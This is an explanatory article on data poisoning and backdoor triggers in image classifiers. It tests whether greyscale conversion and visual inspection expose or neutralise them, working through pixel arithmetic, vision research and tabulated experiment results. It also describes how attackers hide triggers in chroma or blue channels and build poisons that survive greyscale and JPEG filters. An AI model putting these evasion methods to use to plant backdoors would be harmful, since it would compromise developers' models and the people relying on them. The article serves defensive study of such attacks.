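# Greyscale conversion and visual inspection as checks for hidden triggers in images

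## How hidden triggers enter image data and how people look for them

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes, such as handwritten digits, kinds of animal or traffic signs. Developers collect pictures, label them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers (its weights) until its answers agree with the labels as often as possible. The training depends only on these pictures and labels, so someone who can alter even a small part of them can plant a rule that the developers never intended.

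Security researchers call such a rule a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary pictures but gives the answer the attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears. Poisoned images are the training images that the attacker altered or mislabelled to create the backdoor. Because the trigger must be somewhere in the picture, two simple checks are to have a person look at the images and to have a program remove their colour in case the pattern depends on it.

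### How a yellow square becomes a rule

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They started with 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They copied some of the stop sign pictures and added a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of each sign. They then labelled the copies "speed limit", added them to the original pictures and trained a network on the combined set.

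The network picks up the square because doing so lowers the error that training tries to reduce. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write this error as the sum of the error on the clean images and the error on the poisoned ones. A network that has learned "red octagon means stop" gets the clean stop signs right and the altered copies wrong. To reduce the remaining error, it needs a feature that separates the two groups, and the square is the obvious one. Gu and colleagues found some evidence of this in one of their traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in a late layer became active only when the trigger was present.

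The poisoned network would have passed the test a buyer is likely to run, which is to measure accuracy on clean signs. It averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. But it classified 90.3% of the stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of images carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell more than the average, from 88.3% to 82.9%, so a buyer with separate figures for each class and an honestly trained network for comparison might have become suspicious. A buyer who outsources the training usually lacks that second network. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

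The poisoning rate is the share of poisoned images in the training set. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a survey that includes its own experiments, lists published attacks with rates from 0.5% to 50%. A low rate makes the backdoor harder to plant but also harder to notice. After training 11,120 backdoored models, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues concluded that the size of the trigger has more influence than the poisoning rate. This helps visual inspection a little, because a larger trigger is also easier to see.

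Papers calculate the poisoning rate differently. Abad and colleagues divide the number of poisoned images by the size of the original set, while Guo and colleagues divide by the size of the set after poisoning, so adding 5,000 poisoned images to 50,000 gives a rate of 10% by the first method and 9.1% by the second. Guo and colleagues also give a separate rate for each class, which is often more useful to a human reviewer. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images, all with the same label, to a set of ten classes with 5,000 images each, the overall rate is about 1%. The rate within the class that has that label is about 9%, so a reviewer looking through it would see a poisoned image about once in every eleven.

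All of this assumes that the reviewer has the training images. Poisoned images can arrive through large public collections, which often include images from untrusted contributors. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes other routes for backdoors, including ready-made networks that already contain one and weight files altered after training. A developer who downloads such a network may be able to inspect only the images that the model later receives in use.

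The evidence comes overwhelmingly from laboratories. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world. The real cases it describes involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, but no image classifiers.

### Patches, faint noise and whole-image changes

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels. Each pixel has three whole numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 (none) to 255 (the most). Pure yellow is 255, 255, 0. CIFAR-10, a widely used test collection of 60,000 images in ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 numbers. A common size for pictures in the larger ImageNet collection is 224 by 224, or 150,528 numbers. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between an altered image and its original,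 and attacks differ considerably in how they spread it.

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) re-created 20 published attacks and sorted them into three families. One family, local patches, strongly changes a small region of the image. Examples include the yellow square, a watermark, a picture of a mug pasted onto the image, and a black-and-white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the corner square covers 16 of the 1,024 pixels, about 1.6%. Viewed at a comfortable size, it looks something like a sticker that does not belong.

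Some triggers are just as local but much less suspicious. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish "semantic" triggers, such as a pair of glasses on a face, from other kinds. A viewer can see the glasses but has no reason to suspect them.

Faint noise instead changes many pixels slightly. The attacker usually computes the changes from a network's own responses, so they form no recognisable shape. When visible, they tend to look like grain or mottling, most noticeable in flat areas such as sky or a plain wall. A stop sign altered this way still looks like a stop sign with nothing stuck to it, though it may look a little dirty.

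The third family, global transformations, alters the whole picture in a regular way. Liu and colleagues include an Instagram colour filter, which tints every object without moving it, and blending, which lays a second picture (Hello Kitty in their tests) faintly over the first. A ramp adds a gradual change of brightness across the frame, and warping bends outlines slightly. These attacks vary widely in how visible they are. A strong tint is obvious, though viewers may take it for the photographer's taste, whereas a gentle warp is hard to notice without the original for comparison.

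Papers on faint noise usually state a perturbation limit, the largest change they allow to any colour value. With a limit of 8 out of 255, each of a pixel's three colour values may rise or fall by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. A pixel at (120, 64, 200) may therefore end up anywhere between (112, 56, 192) and (128, 72, 208). The limit doesn't restrict how many values change, so all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change at once.

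*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) treats noise within 8 out of 255 as imperceptible, based on earlier studies. This limit is a convention and deserves some suspicion. Liu and colleagues used it as their default for noise attacks, and they report that most of the attacks they tested, across the three families, were not stealthy to human eyes. The limit is also a poor guide to visibility outside the noise family. A patch that turns a black pixel white changes all three of its colour values by 255. A warp that shifts a sharp edge sideways by one pixel can change the values along that edge almost as much, yet a viewer may not notice it.

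### Tampering that is not a backdoor

Two other kinds of tampering use similar-looking changes, and results about them are easy to mistake for results about backdoors.

An availability poison is a set of small changes to most or all of the training images that stops a model from learning useful features. People often use it to protect pictures of themselves. Huang and colleagues designed their "unlearnable examples" for people who post selfies and want them to be useless to companies that collect faces from the internet. For each image, they search for a small change that brings the model's error on that image close to zero. Training then has almost no error left to reduce, so the model learns next to nothing from the real content. When every CIFAR-10 training image was altered, a standard network reached 19.93% accuracy on clean test images, compared with about 95% for the same network trained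 on clean data and 10% for random guessing.

The effect depended heavily on the share of images altered. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of the images, accuracy recovered to 86.85%, slightly above the 84.30% from training on the clean 20% alone. Newer methods may need a smaller share of altered images. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 91.16% accuracy from training on a clean half of the data alone and 69.68% after adding unlearnable examples. A typical backdoor still needs far fewer altered images, and can work with a few in a hundred. As NIST points out, ordinary accuracy figures usually expose an availability poison, because the model becomes bad at everything. A backdoored model still scores well on images without the trigger.

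In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data unchanged and alters only the images given to a finished model, looking for small changes that make it give a wrong answer. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples, and Gu and colleagues compare them to bugs in a model that no one has tampered with. Inspecting the training set cannot find them. In a backdoor attack through poisoned data, the attacker must alter the training images first and later the image meant to trigger the backdoor.

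The distinction affects how useful the evidence on faint noise is to someone checking a dataset. Liu and colleagues list twelve attacks in the noise family, of which nine are evasion attacks and three are backdoors, while all five of their local patches are backdoors. A finding that people miss faint noise is weak evidence that a reviewer would miss a stop sign that has a yellow square on it and is labelled "speed limit".

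### Looking at the images, and taking out the colour

That reviewer has two clues, the square and the label. The label is the easier one to notice, because anyone can see that an octagon reading STOP is in the wrong folder, even without knowing what a trigger is. In clean-label poisoning, every altered image keeps the label a person would give it, so the reviewer has only the picture to go on. Reviewers can also use automated detectors for part of the search. These programs look for training images that a network represents in an unusual way.

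Greyscale conversion replaces the three colour values of each pixel with one brightness value, a weighted sum of the three. People propose it for two purposes. As a viewing aid, it is meant to help a person see a pattern that the colours of the scene might otherwise hide. The test is how many altered images the viewer identifies and how many clean ones the viewer wrongly flags. As a filter, it is meant to destroy the pattern without anyone having to look at the images. A developer can convert the training images, so that the model never receives colour images, or convert only the images given to a finished model, in the hope that the trigger will no longer work. The test is how the model behaves afterwards.

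Greyscale conversion can substantially weaken a poison without revealing which images carry it or what it looks like. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) tests conversion as a filter before training on CIFAR-10. Against the kind of error-minimising noise that Huang and colleagues introduced, conversion raised test accuracy from 10.10% to 69.29%, still below the 92.80% reached with clean images converted the same way. Against another poison, TAP, it raised accuracy only from 25.90% to 26.36%.

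Both of those are availability poisons, so neither result shows how greyscale conversion would affect a backdoor. A backdoored model needs to recognise only one pattern, and a square trigger has edges and brightness as well as colour. The earliest backdoor experiments are more relevant. Before turning to traffic signs, Gu and colleagues worked with MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, and one of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right-hand corner. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. In the worst case, the model failed to give the attacker's chosen answer for 0.09% of the images with the bright pixel, and the error on clean digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. A person who knew where to look could have seen the pixel, because that corner is always dark in the untouched images. Greyscale conversion would have changed nothing,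 because the images were already greyscale.

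## What greyscale conversion removes and what it keeps

Greyscale conversion would not remove the bright pixel that Gu and colleagues added to handwritten digits, because the pixel had no colour. In a colour photograph, how much of a trigger remains depends on how the conversion combines red, green and blue. This calculation is simple enough to predict much of the outcome before training a model.

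### Three numbers become one

The usual formula comes from ITU's *Studio encoding parameters of digital television* (2011), a standard from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

R, G and B are the pixel's red, green and blue values. Y is its luma, the brightness value that greyscale conversion keeps. The conversion discards chroma, which is the colour information. Image software for machine learning uses practically the same weights. The documentation page *transform_rgb_to_grayscale*, for example, gives 0.2989, 0.5870 and 0.1140. Because the weights add up to 1, a pixel with three equal values keeps its value, so black, white and all greys do not change.

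A purple pixel with the values (120, 64, 200) has a luma of 35.88 + 37.57 + 22.80 = 96.25, which the computer rounds to 96. Some programs then write 96 into all three channels so that the file works with a network built for colour pictures, but this adds no information.

There are 16,777,216 possible colours and only 256 greys, so on average about 65,500 colours share each grey. Conversion can therefore make different colours identical. It always turns identical colours into the same grey, so it cannot create a trace of tampering that the colour picture lacked.

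### Which changes cancel out

A perturbation changes a pixel's red, green and blue by some amounts ΔR, ΔG and ΔB. The change in luma is the same weighted sum, so the perturbation vanishes when

0.299ΔR + 0.587ΔG + 0.114ΔB ≈ 0

The table applies five changes, all within the common limit of 8 out of 255, to the purple pixel.

| Change to (R, G, B) | Change in luma | Stored grey value (originally 96) |
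|---|---|---|
| (+8, −4, 0) | 2.392 − 2.348 = 0.044 | 96 |
| (+8, +8, +8) | 8 | 104 |
| (+8, 0, 0) | 2.392 | 99 |
| (0, +8, 0) | 4.696 | 101 |
| (0, 0, +8) | 0.912 | 97 |

In the first row, the extra red almost exactly offsets the missing green, and rounding usually removes the remainder. However, a pixel with a luma of 96.48 would now round up to 97, and if the fractions are evenly spread, this happens to about 4% of the pixels that receive the change. An equal change to all three colours is kept in full. A change to blue alone leaves a difference of about one grey level, which is too small for most people to notice, but a network receives it as exactly as any other difference.

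Greyscale conversion removes a colour change completely only if the changes in red, green and blue cancel out in the luma formula, which rarely happens with noise that wasn't designed around the formula. Suppose an attack moves each pixel's red, green and blue values up or down by exactly 8 levels. Luma then changes by 8, 6.2, 3.2 or 1.4 levels, depending on which values move in the same direction. If the directions are random and independent, the typical (root-mean-square) change is 5.3 levels, about two thirds of the noise's original strength. Greyscale conversion should therefore weaken such noise but is unlikely to remove it.

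Even a change balanced to preserve luma can leave a trace in very bright or very dark areas, because no channel value can go above 255 or below 0. For example, adding (+8, −4, 0) to the pixel (252, 100, 100) raises red by only 3, so luma falls by about 1.5 levels.

The result also depends on the weights. Another ITU standard, for high-definition television, uses the weights 0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722. With these, a change of (+8, −4, 0) lowers luma by 1.2 levels, enough to leave a faint mark. Converting the images twice, once with each set of weights, helps against some changes, but two weighted sums cannot determine three channel values. A change of (−3, 0, +8), for example, changes luma by less than a tenth of a level under either formula. Viewing each colour channel separately avoids the problem.

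### When colour was the clue

Greyscale conversion can hide something that was obvious in colour. Pure red, (255, 0, 0), has a luma of 0.299 × 255, or about 76. A pure red square on a dark grey wall with a value of 76 is easy to see in the original but disappears after conversion. Adjusting the contrast can't bring it back, because the square and the wall now have the same pixel value.

The yellow square from the traffic-sign experiment would usually remain more visible after conversion. Pure yellow has a luma of 226, which is 150 levels brighter than pure red, so the square would stand out on a pure red sign. Where it overlapped the sign's white lettering, the difference would be only 29 levels, and on a light grey background with a luma of 226 it would disappear. Real paint and paper are less saturated, but the same reasoning applies. A coloured patch's visibility in greyscale depends on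 its background, so the same trigger may be easy to see in some poisoned images and nearly invisible in others.

Luma also only approximates brightness. The ITU formula applies to gamma-corrected values, which have been through a curve and no longer rise in proportion to the light. For values that are proportional to light, Blythe (1999), in *Conversion to Luminance*, recommends weights of 0.3086, 0.6094 and 0.0820 and reports the objection that the television weights are wrong for such values. On the curve in the television standard, a grey of 76 stands for about 10% of the light of white, whereas Blythe's weights give pure red about 31%. The red square is therefore brighter than the wall as well as redder, and conversion removes both differences. A uniform area in the greyscale version doesn't show that the original was uniform, even in brightness.

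### When colour gets in the way

Greyscale conversion could plausibly help a viewer in one situation, when a trigger differs from its surroundings in brightness but strong, irregular colours in the scene may draw attention away from it. For example, if a faint grey grid lies over a flower bed, conversion would remove the distracting colour and leave the grid.

Laboratory studies support the mechanism. In *Chromatic variations suppress suprathreshold brightness variations*, Kingdom, Bell and colleagues (2010) adjusted colour and brightness contrasts until viewers judged them equal. Viewers needed 48% more brightness contrast, relative to colour contrast, when the two were combined in the pattern than when they were separated. From a second experiment, the researchers concluded that colour was masking brightness. The brightness variations they tested were strong enough to see, so the result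 does not show whether removing colour would reveal noise that is close to invisible.

Weak colour can mask brightness contrast more than strong colour does. In *Suppression of Luminance Contrast Sensitivity by Weak Color Presentation*, Negishi and Shinomori (2021) asked people to judge the brightness contrast of a striped pattern with patches attached to it. People did worse with weakly coloured patches than with strongly coloured or grey ones. If that carries over to photographs, pictures with muted colours might benefit from conversion too, and a reviewer could not choose which images to convert just by looking for vivid ones.

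The most dramatic results come from animals and people with reduced colour vision. In *Color Perception in Protanomalous Female Macaca fascicularis*, macaques with reduced colour vision were right about 90% of the time when telling apart patterns camouflaged with irrelevant colour, while those with full colour vision did no better than chance. The review *Finding a signal hidden among noise* reports that people with colour vision deficiencies also have an advantage when colour is irrelevant to a search, but cautions that the test images were highly artificial. Experimenters can design an image in which colour only distracts, whereas in a photograph colour usually helps to separate one object from another.

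Tests with natural scenes are much less encouraging. *Relative advantages of dichromatic and trichromatic color vision in camouflage breaking* (Troscianko, Wilson-Aggarwal and colleagues, 2017) used two online games in which players searched photographs for camouflaged birds and eggs. The photographs were either in full colour or had their red and green channels averaged, which leaves only blue–yellow colour differences. Players found nightjars, mottled brown birds that nest on the ground, 135,968 times and eggs 22,810 times. They were faster overall in full colour in both games.

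The egg game had one result in favour of reduced colour. Players learned faster with it, and by the end of a 20-picture session they were about as quick as players with full colour. Troscianko and colleagues suggest that removing distracting colour may have helped players learn, but also allow that the players may just have been getting used to the odd colours. The session was too short to show whether they would have become quicker than the players with full colour.

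A dataset reviewer can draw only limited conclusions from the games. Players chose which version to play, so the groups may have differed from the start. The analysis also left out every picture in which a player failed to find the target within 30 seconds, so it measures how quickly people found targets, while a reviewer mostly cares about missed targets.

In *Optimizing colour for camouflage and visibility using deep learning*, targets in forest and desert scenes were also harder to detect in simulated reduced colour than in full colour. *Color needs luminance for visual selection during scene search* (Cajar and Laubrock, 2026) reviews experiments in which removing colour altogether consistently made searches slower and less accurate. The people in those experiments were looking for objects or pieces of a scene they knew about in advance, which is easier than looking for an unknown trigger.

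None of these experiments used poisoned images. Together, they indicate that greyscale is a reasonable second view for a reviewer who also has the colour version on screen, but a poor replacement for it.

### Why faint colour changes are harder to see

The eye has three types of cone, the receptors for colour, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths, or roughly red, green and blue. Cajar and Laubrock explain that the brightness signal adds the responses of the long- and medium-wave cones, while the colour signals come from differences between cones. The short-wave cones contribute to colour but not to this brightness signal. That fits the small weight of blue in the luma formula, though a screen's blue light still adds a little to brightness because it also slightly stimulates the other cones.

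*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes in the blue channel are less noticeable than changes in the other colours, and attack designers make use of this. Greyscale conversion also shrinks blue changes the most, to 11% of their size, but strong ones still leave a trace. Raising blue by 80 adds about 9 grey levels, which is more than the full strength of a typical faint-noise attack.

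Colour vision is also usually thought to be weak at fine detail. According to the review *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship*, the brightness system should resolve much finer patterns because it can draw on any type of cone. Television engineers have long relied on a similar difference. The ITU standard's main format stores 720 brightness samples per line but only 360 of each colour signal, and many image and video formats, including JPEG, also store fewer colour samples. This compression may blur a fine colour pattern before anyone converts the image to greyscale.

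In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) moved a screen towards and away from 18 viewers to find the finest pattern each could detect. The limit, in pixels per degree of the visual field, averaged 94 for black-and-white patterns, 89 for red–green and 53 for yellow–violet. When people look straight at a pattern, they therefore see red–green detail almost as sharply as brightness detail, and only yellow–violet detail shows the large drop that the compression formats assume. The researchers did not adjust the colours to each viewer's own perception of equal brightness, so a slight brightness difference may have helped some viewers detect the red–green patterns.

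Resolution falls faster for colour than for black and white away from the centre of gaze. At 10 degrees from the centre, the limit was 2.3 times lower for black-and-white patterns, 4.9 times lower for red–green and 4.8 times lower for yellow–violet, leaving roughly 41, 18 and 11 pixels per degree respectively. The photographs in Cajar and Laubrock's experiment had about 44 pixels per degree on the screen. A viewer looking directly at a strong colour pattern one pixel wide in one of them could in principle resolve it, but not while looking elsewhere in the picture.

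People use the edges of their vision to decide where to look next. To test how colour and brightness guide this, Cajar and Laubrock had 35 students search photographs for objects such as a watering can. Using an eye tracker, they kept the area around each student's gaze normal and removed either the colour or nearly all the brightness differences from the rest of the photograph. Removing colour slowed the search only when the normal area was smallest, with a radius of 4 degrees, or about 5 cm on the screen. Removing brightness differences slowed it at both 4 and 6 degrees. They conclude that colour helps mainly where brightness has already marked out an object. A trigger made only of chroma would therefore do little to attract a reviewer's gaze, and the reviewer might look at it only by chance.

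Zooming in makes fine patterns coarser, which removes most of the resolution problem, but it doesn't make the change any less faint. Ashraf and colleagues used high-contrast patterns, and a shift of 8 out of 255 has much lower contrast.

In *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues spread a faint repeating trigger pattern across the whole picture. They confined it to the chroma channels, on the grounds that people are less sensitive to changes there. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.97%. To show that the trigger is invisible, they rely mainly on example pictures and image-similarity scores, which are weaker evidence than a test with viewers.

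A trigger confined to chroma is hard to see, but greyscale conversion discards chroma, so a greyscale filter should remove nearly all of the trigger apart from traces left by rounding and by values that reach 0 or 255. Inspecting the greyscale version would therefore be useless for detecting chroma triggers, and finding nothing there is no evidence that the original image has none.

The attacker can respond by moving the pattern into brightness. Wang and colleagues had to do this with the MNIST digits, which are greyscale, and the attack success rate was 99.94%. However, people see brightness patterns better than colour patterns, so a greyscale filter may push an attacker towards triggers that a careful viewer is more likely to find. The chance of detection depends on the pattern's strength, and a faint brightness pattern may get past both checks.

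### Predictions for six kinds of pattern

The table applies the arithmetic and the vision research to the main kinds of trigger. It assumes the standard weights and a viewer who sees only the greyscale version. The middle column is fairly reliable about pixels, but only experiments can show how much of a surviving pattern a model will learn. The last column is more speculative because it extends results about birds, eggs and test patterns to tampered images.

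| Pattern | Does it survive conversion? | Does it become easier to see? |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | Usually, if its luma differs from the background. Yellow on red keeps a gap of 150 levels, while pure red on a grey of 76 vanishes. | Usually harder, because the colour contrast has gone. |
| Black-and-white patch | Yes, with its own values unchanged. | Possibly easier in a scene with distracting colours. It may be harder if its lack of colour was what made it stand out. |
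| Brightness noise (equal changes to red, green and blue) | Yes, at full strength. | Possibly easier where strong colours masked it. This is the best case for greyscale viewing, but very faint noise may stay invisible. |
| Chroma noise | Very little, if the changes cancel in luma. Noise that is independent in each channel keeps about two thirds of its strength. | Harder, and often impossible. |
| Colour filter | In part. The tint goes, but any change in brightness or contrast stays. A warm tint of (+20, 0, −20) leaves the picture about 4 levels brighter. | Harder, because the remainder looks like an ordinary difference in exposure. |
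| Geometric warp | Yes, wherever the bent edges separate areas of different luma. | Little change. The viewer still needs the original, or a line known to be straight, for comparison. |

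## Experiments on models trained or tested with greyscale images

Most experiments on what a network learns from greyscale images concern availability poisons. Tests on backdoors are much rarer.

### Greyscale against twelve availability poisons

In *Going Grayscale*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) amplified the noise that Huang and colleagues' error-minimising method adds to CIFAR-10 images. They saw that it differed strongly between the red, green and blue channels but varied little across each image. They then converted the poisoned training images to greyscale and trained a network on them. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on clean test images rose from 24.47% to 90.06%. With clean training images, the conversion lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points, from 94.58% to 93.04%.

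Until then, the only known effective defence against this poison was adversarial training, which keeps altering the training images to make them as hard as possible for the current network. It reached 84.75% accuracy in the same comparison, but it takes far more computing, and on clean data it lowered accuracy by about 9 points.

*Going Grayscale* also tests the case where a developer already has some clean images. Training in colour on a clean 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set gave 63.89% accuracy. Adding another 30% as clean images raised accuracy to 89.26%, but adding the same number of poisoned images left it 22 points lower than with clean images, barely better than adding none. Greyscale conversion reduced the gap between the two to about half a point.

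Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) extended the test to twelve poisons in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*. They poisoned the whole CIFAR-10 training set, filtered the images and trained ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, on them. Nine of the poisons could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The other three had different kinds of limits; the one-pixel poison, for example, could change a single pixel by any amount. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. "Partly trained" and "fully trained" describe the network that the poison's maker used to compute the noise.

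| Poison | Network used to compute the noise | No filter | Greyscale | JPEG, quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 94.68% | 92.41% | 85.38% |
| Deep Confuse | Partly trained | 16.30% | 93.07% | 81.84% |
| Neural tangent (NTGA) | Partly trained | 42.46% | 74.32% | 69.49% |
| Error-minimising | Partly trained | 21.05% | 93.01% | 81.50% |
| Robust error-minimising | Partly trained | 25.44% | 92.84% | 82.28% |
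| ShortcutGen | Partly trained | 33.05% | 86.42% | 79.49% |
| TensorClog | Fully trained | 88.70% | 79.75% | 85.29% |
| Hypocritical | Fully trained | 71.54% | 61.86% | 85.45% |
| Targeted adversarial (TAP) | Fully trained | 8.17% | 9.11% | 83.87% |
| Self-ensemble (SEP) | Fully trained | 3.85% | 3.57% | 84.37% |
| Synthetic patches | None | 19.07% | 82.47% | 83.01% |
| Autoregressive | None | 13.28% | 34.04% | 85.15% |
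| One-pixel | None | 36.55% | 42.44% | 82.53% |

Greyscale undid the error-minimising poison almost completely but helped only slightly against the one-pixel poison. It had practically no effect on the targeted adversarial poison, where accuracy stayed below the 10% expected from random guessing. Accuracy fell for three poisons, most seriously for the hypocritical poison, where it dropped by ten points. The drop for SEP is too small to matter, and TensorClog hardly works at this perturbation limit, so there was little lost accuracy for a filter to restore.

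Part of that drop may occur because the networks in the table were trained on greyscale images but tested on colour ones. When Liu, Zhao and Larson also converted the test images to greyscale, accuracy for the hypocritical poison was 75.20%, slightly above the result with no filter. But for the robust error-minimising poison, converting the test images lowered accuracy from 92.84% to 73.38%. The experiments don't show why, so a developer should try both arrangements.

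The autoregressive result is also somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper lists 69.37% for what appears to be the same test, about twice the figure above.

### Why smooth colour patterns disappear

Liu, Zhao and Larson attribute the split to how fully the network used to compute the noise had been trained. Networks tend to learn broad, smooth patterns before fine detail, so a partly trained network produces noise with smooth areas that differ strongly between colour channels, while a fully trained network produces fine-grained noise. They checked this by computing noise with the same network after 1, 2, 3, 30 and 60 passes through the data. The noise became visibly finer with more training, whether it was designed to minimise or to maximise the error.

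Greyscale conversion makes the three channels identical, which removes any pattern that depends on differences between them. It doesn't blur the image, so a fine pattern of light and dark stays sharp. Most of the results in the table are consistent with this. Greyscale brought accuracy to between 74% and 93% for all five poisons made with partly trained networks, but failed against the two strongest poisons made with fully trained networks. The results for poisons made without a network also fit fairly well, since the synthetic patches are coarse and the autoregressive noise is a fine texture.

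Under the luma formula, some of the coloured noise should survive as changes in brightness, so the recovery should have been less complete. This is more puzzling in light of a further experiment on the error-minimising poison, in which Liu, Zhao and Larson copied one channel of each training image into the other two instead of taking a weighted sum. Copying red keeps everything the poison did to the red values, yet accuracy still reached 86.60%. It was 86.73% with green, 87.91% with blue and 91.83% with a plain average of the three.

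The network probably relied on comparing channels. In most photographs the red, green and blue channels look much alike, so subtracting one from another cancels most of the scene and leaves the coloured noise. When all three are identical, subtraction cancels the noise too, and any noise left in the image is mixed with the picture's full contrast. This would explain the single-channel results, but Liu, Zhao and Larson didn't test it directly.

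Tests confirmed that the networks had learned the noise. A network trained on error-minimising poison correctly classified only 16.77% of clean test images, but 99.85% of test images with the same kind of noise added. Filtering those noisy images reduced accuracy to 11.89%, close to random guessing.

### JPEG and coarser colours

JPEG compression is a natural comparison because it mainly removes fine detail, which greyscale conversion keeps. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine waves, and stores the fine waves less precisely or drops them. The quality setting controls how much it discards, and Liu, Zhao and Larson set it to 10, which is very low.

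At that setting, JPEG was much more consistent than greyscale. Accuracy averaged 82.0% over the twelve poisons with JPEG, compared with 62.7% with greyscale, and JPEG's worst result was 69.49%. However, JPEG lowered accuracy on clean images by nine points, while greyscale lowered it by about two. Milder compression preserved more accuracy on clean images but left more of the poison intact. At quality 90, accuracy was 93.06% for clean images but only 21.98% for the error-minimising poison and 11.97% for the targeted adversarial one.

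Reducing colour depth means rounding each channel to fewer levels. With two bits per channel, there are four levels, each covering 64 of the original values. If values are evenly spread, a change of 8 moves only about one value in eight to another level, compared with about half of them when there are sixteen levels. This fits the results for the error-minimising poison, where accuracy was 36.46% with four levels but only 22.57% with sixteen, hardly better than with no filter. Four levels also lowered accuracy on clean images by six points. Greyscale lowered it by less and was far more effective against this poison.

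Someone who doesn't know which poison to expect can combine greyscale with JPEG. The combination brought accuracy to between 69.86% and 83.09% for all twelve poisons, but lowered it by 11 points on clean images. That loss outweighs the benefit when only a small part of the data is suspect. With error-minimising poison in 10% of the images, accuracy fell from 94.37% without filtering to 92.60% with greyscale and 84.61% with JPEG. Greyscale helped only at high poisoning rates, such as 90%, where it raised accuracy from 79.57% to 89.69%.

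Greyscale conversion can reduce accuracy when images contain a mixture of poisons. Liu, Zhao and Larson added the average of error-minimising and targeted adversarial noise to each image. A network trained on these images reached 36.07% accuracy without a filter, 18.93% with greyscale and 84.62% with JPEG compression. Greyscale probably removed the colour pattern and left only the fine pattern, which is more damaging.

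Results were less consistent on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, whose pictures are larger and more varied than CIFAR-10's. Clean accuracy on this subset was 62.04%. Greyscale raised accuracy for the robust error-minimising poison from 11.12% to 44.70%, while JPEG raised it to only 18.16%. For the targeted adversarial poison, greyscale again had no effect and JPEG recovered about half of the lost accuracy. JPEG is the better general-purpose filter on CIFAR-10, but this ranking doesn't hold for every kind of picture.

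*Going Grayscale* also reports an ImageNet test in which greyscale raised accuracy only from 4.88% to 8.52%. While checking this result, the researchers found a mistake in the published code for the poison, which gave every image in a class the same noise instead of computing it separately for each image. Shared noise is much easier for a network to learn. When they corrected the code, they couldn't make the poison work on 100 classes, so these figures are little evidence of how greyscale affects noise computed for each image.

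### Stronger poisons and poisons made for greyscale

Doubling the perturbation limit to 16 out of 255 makes greyscale less reliable. In the main comparison in *Image Shortcut Squeezing* at this limit, greyscale raised accuracy for the error-minimising poison from 16.33% to only 60.85%. JPEG did about as well, with 63.44%. The appendix lists 80.60% for greyscale and 84.32% for JPEG, apparently for the same poison at the same limit. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the loss of accuracy from the stronger poison could be anywhere from modest to severe. For the robust error-minimising poison, greyscale reached 42.85% and JPEG 76.59%.

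Someone who expects greyscale conversion can design the noise to survive it. *Going Grayscale* includes a poison restricted to equal changes in red, green and blue, which conversion preserves fully. It limited accuracy to about 44% with or without conversion, though results varied by ten points or more between runs. When the researchers also randomly cropped and flipped the pictures while computing the noise, accuracy was 25.98% in colour and 24.98% in greyscale, eliminating almost all of the gain from conversion.

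Liu, Zhao and Larson got similar results. Their version of the error-minimising poison designed to withstand greyscale conversion held accuracy to 16.60% after that conversion, but JPEG compression still restored it to 76.71%. Their attempt to design a poison that withstood JPEG alone failed. The version they designed to withstand both filters was weaker overall, with accuracy of 48.93% with no filter and 66.26% with both.

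Liu, Zhao and Larson concluded that adapted poisons are not an ideal way to defeat their filters. But at a noise limit of 16, the poison designed against both filters held accuracy to 22.68% with greyscale, 28.94% with JPEG and 30.51% with the two together. The stronger noise, some of it now in brightness, is easier to see, which is a drawback for the poisoner. Liu, Zhao and Larson expect better-designed poisons to get past their filters in future.

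### Results from 2024 to 2026

Later experiments found the same broad pattern but not the same exact numbers. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested greyscale during training on CIFAR-10, again with ResNet-18. The table compares its results with those from 2023.

| Training images | Greyscale, 2023 | Greyscale, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.41% | 88.84% |
| Error-minimising | 93.01% | 89.15% |
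| Robust error-minimising | 92.84% | 69.35% |
| Neural tangent (NTGA) | 74.32% | 70.55% |
| Synthetic patches | 82.47% | 82.79% |
| Autoregressive | 34.04% | 38.38% |
| Targeted adversarial (TAP) | 9.11% | 19.38% |
| Self-ensemble (SEP) | 3.57% | 9.61% |

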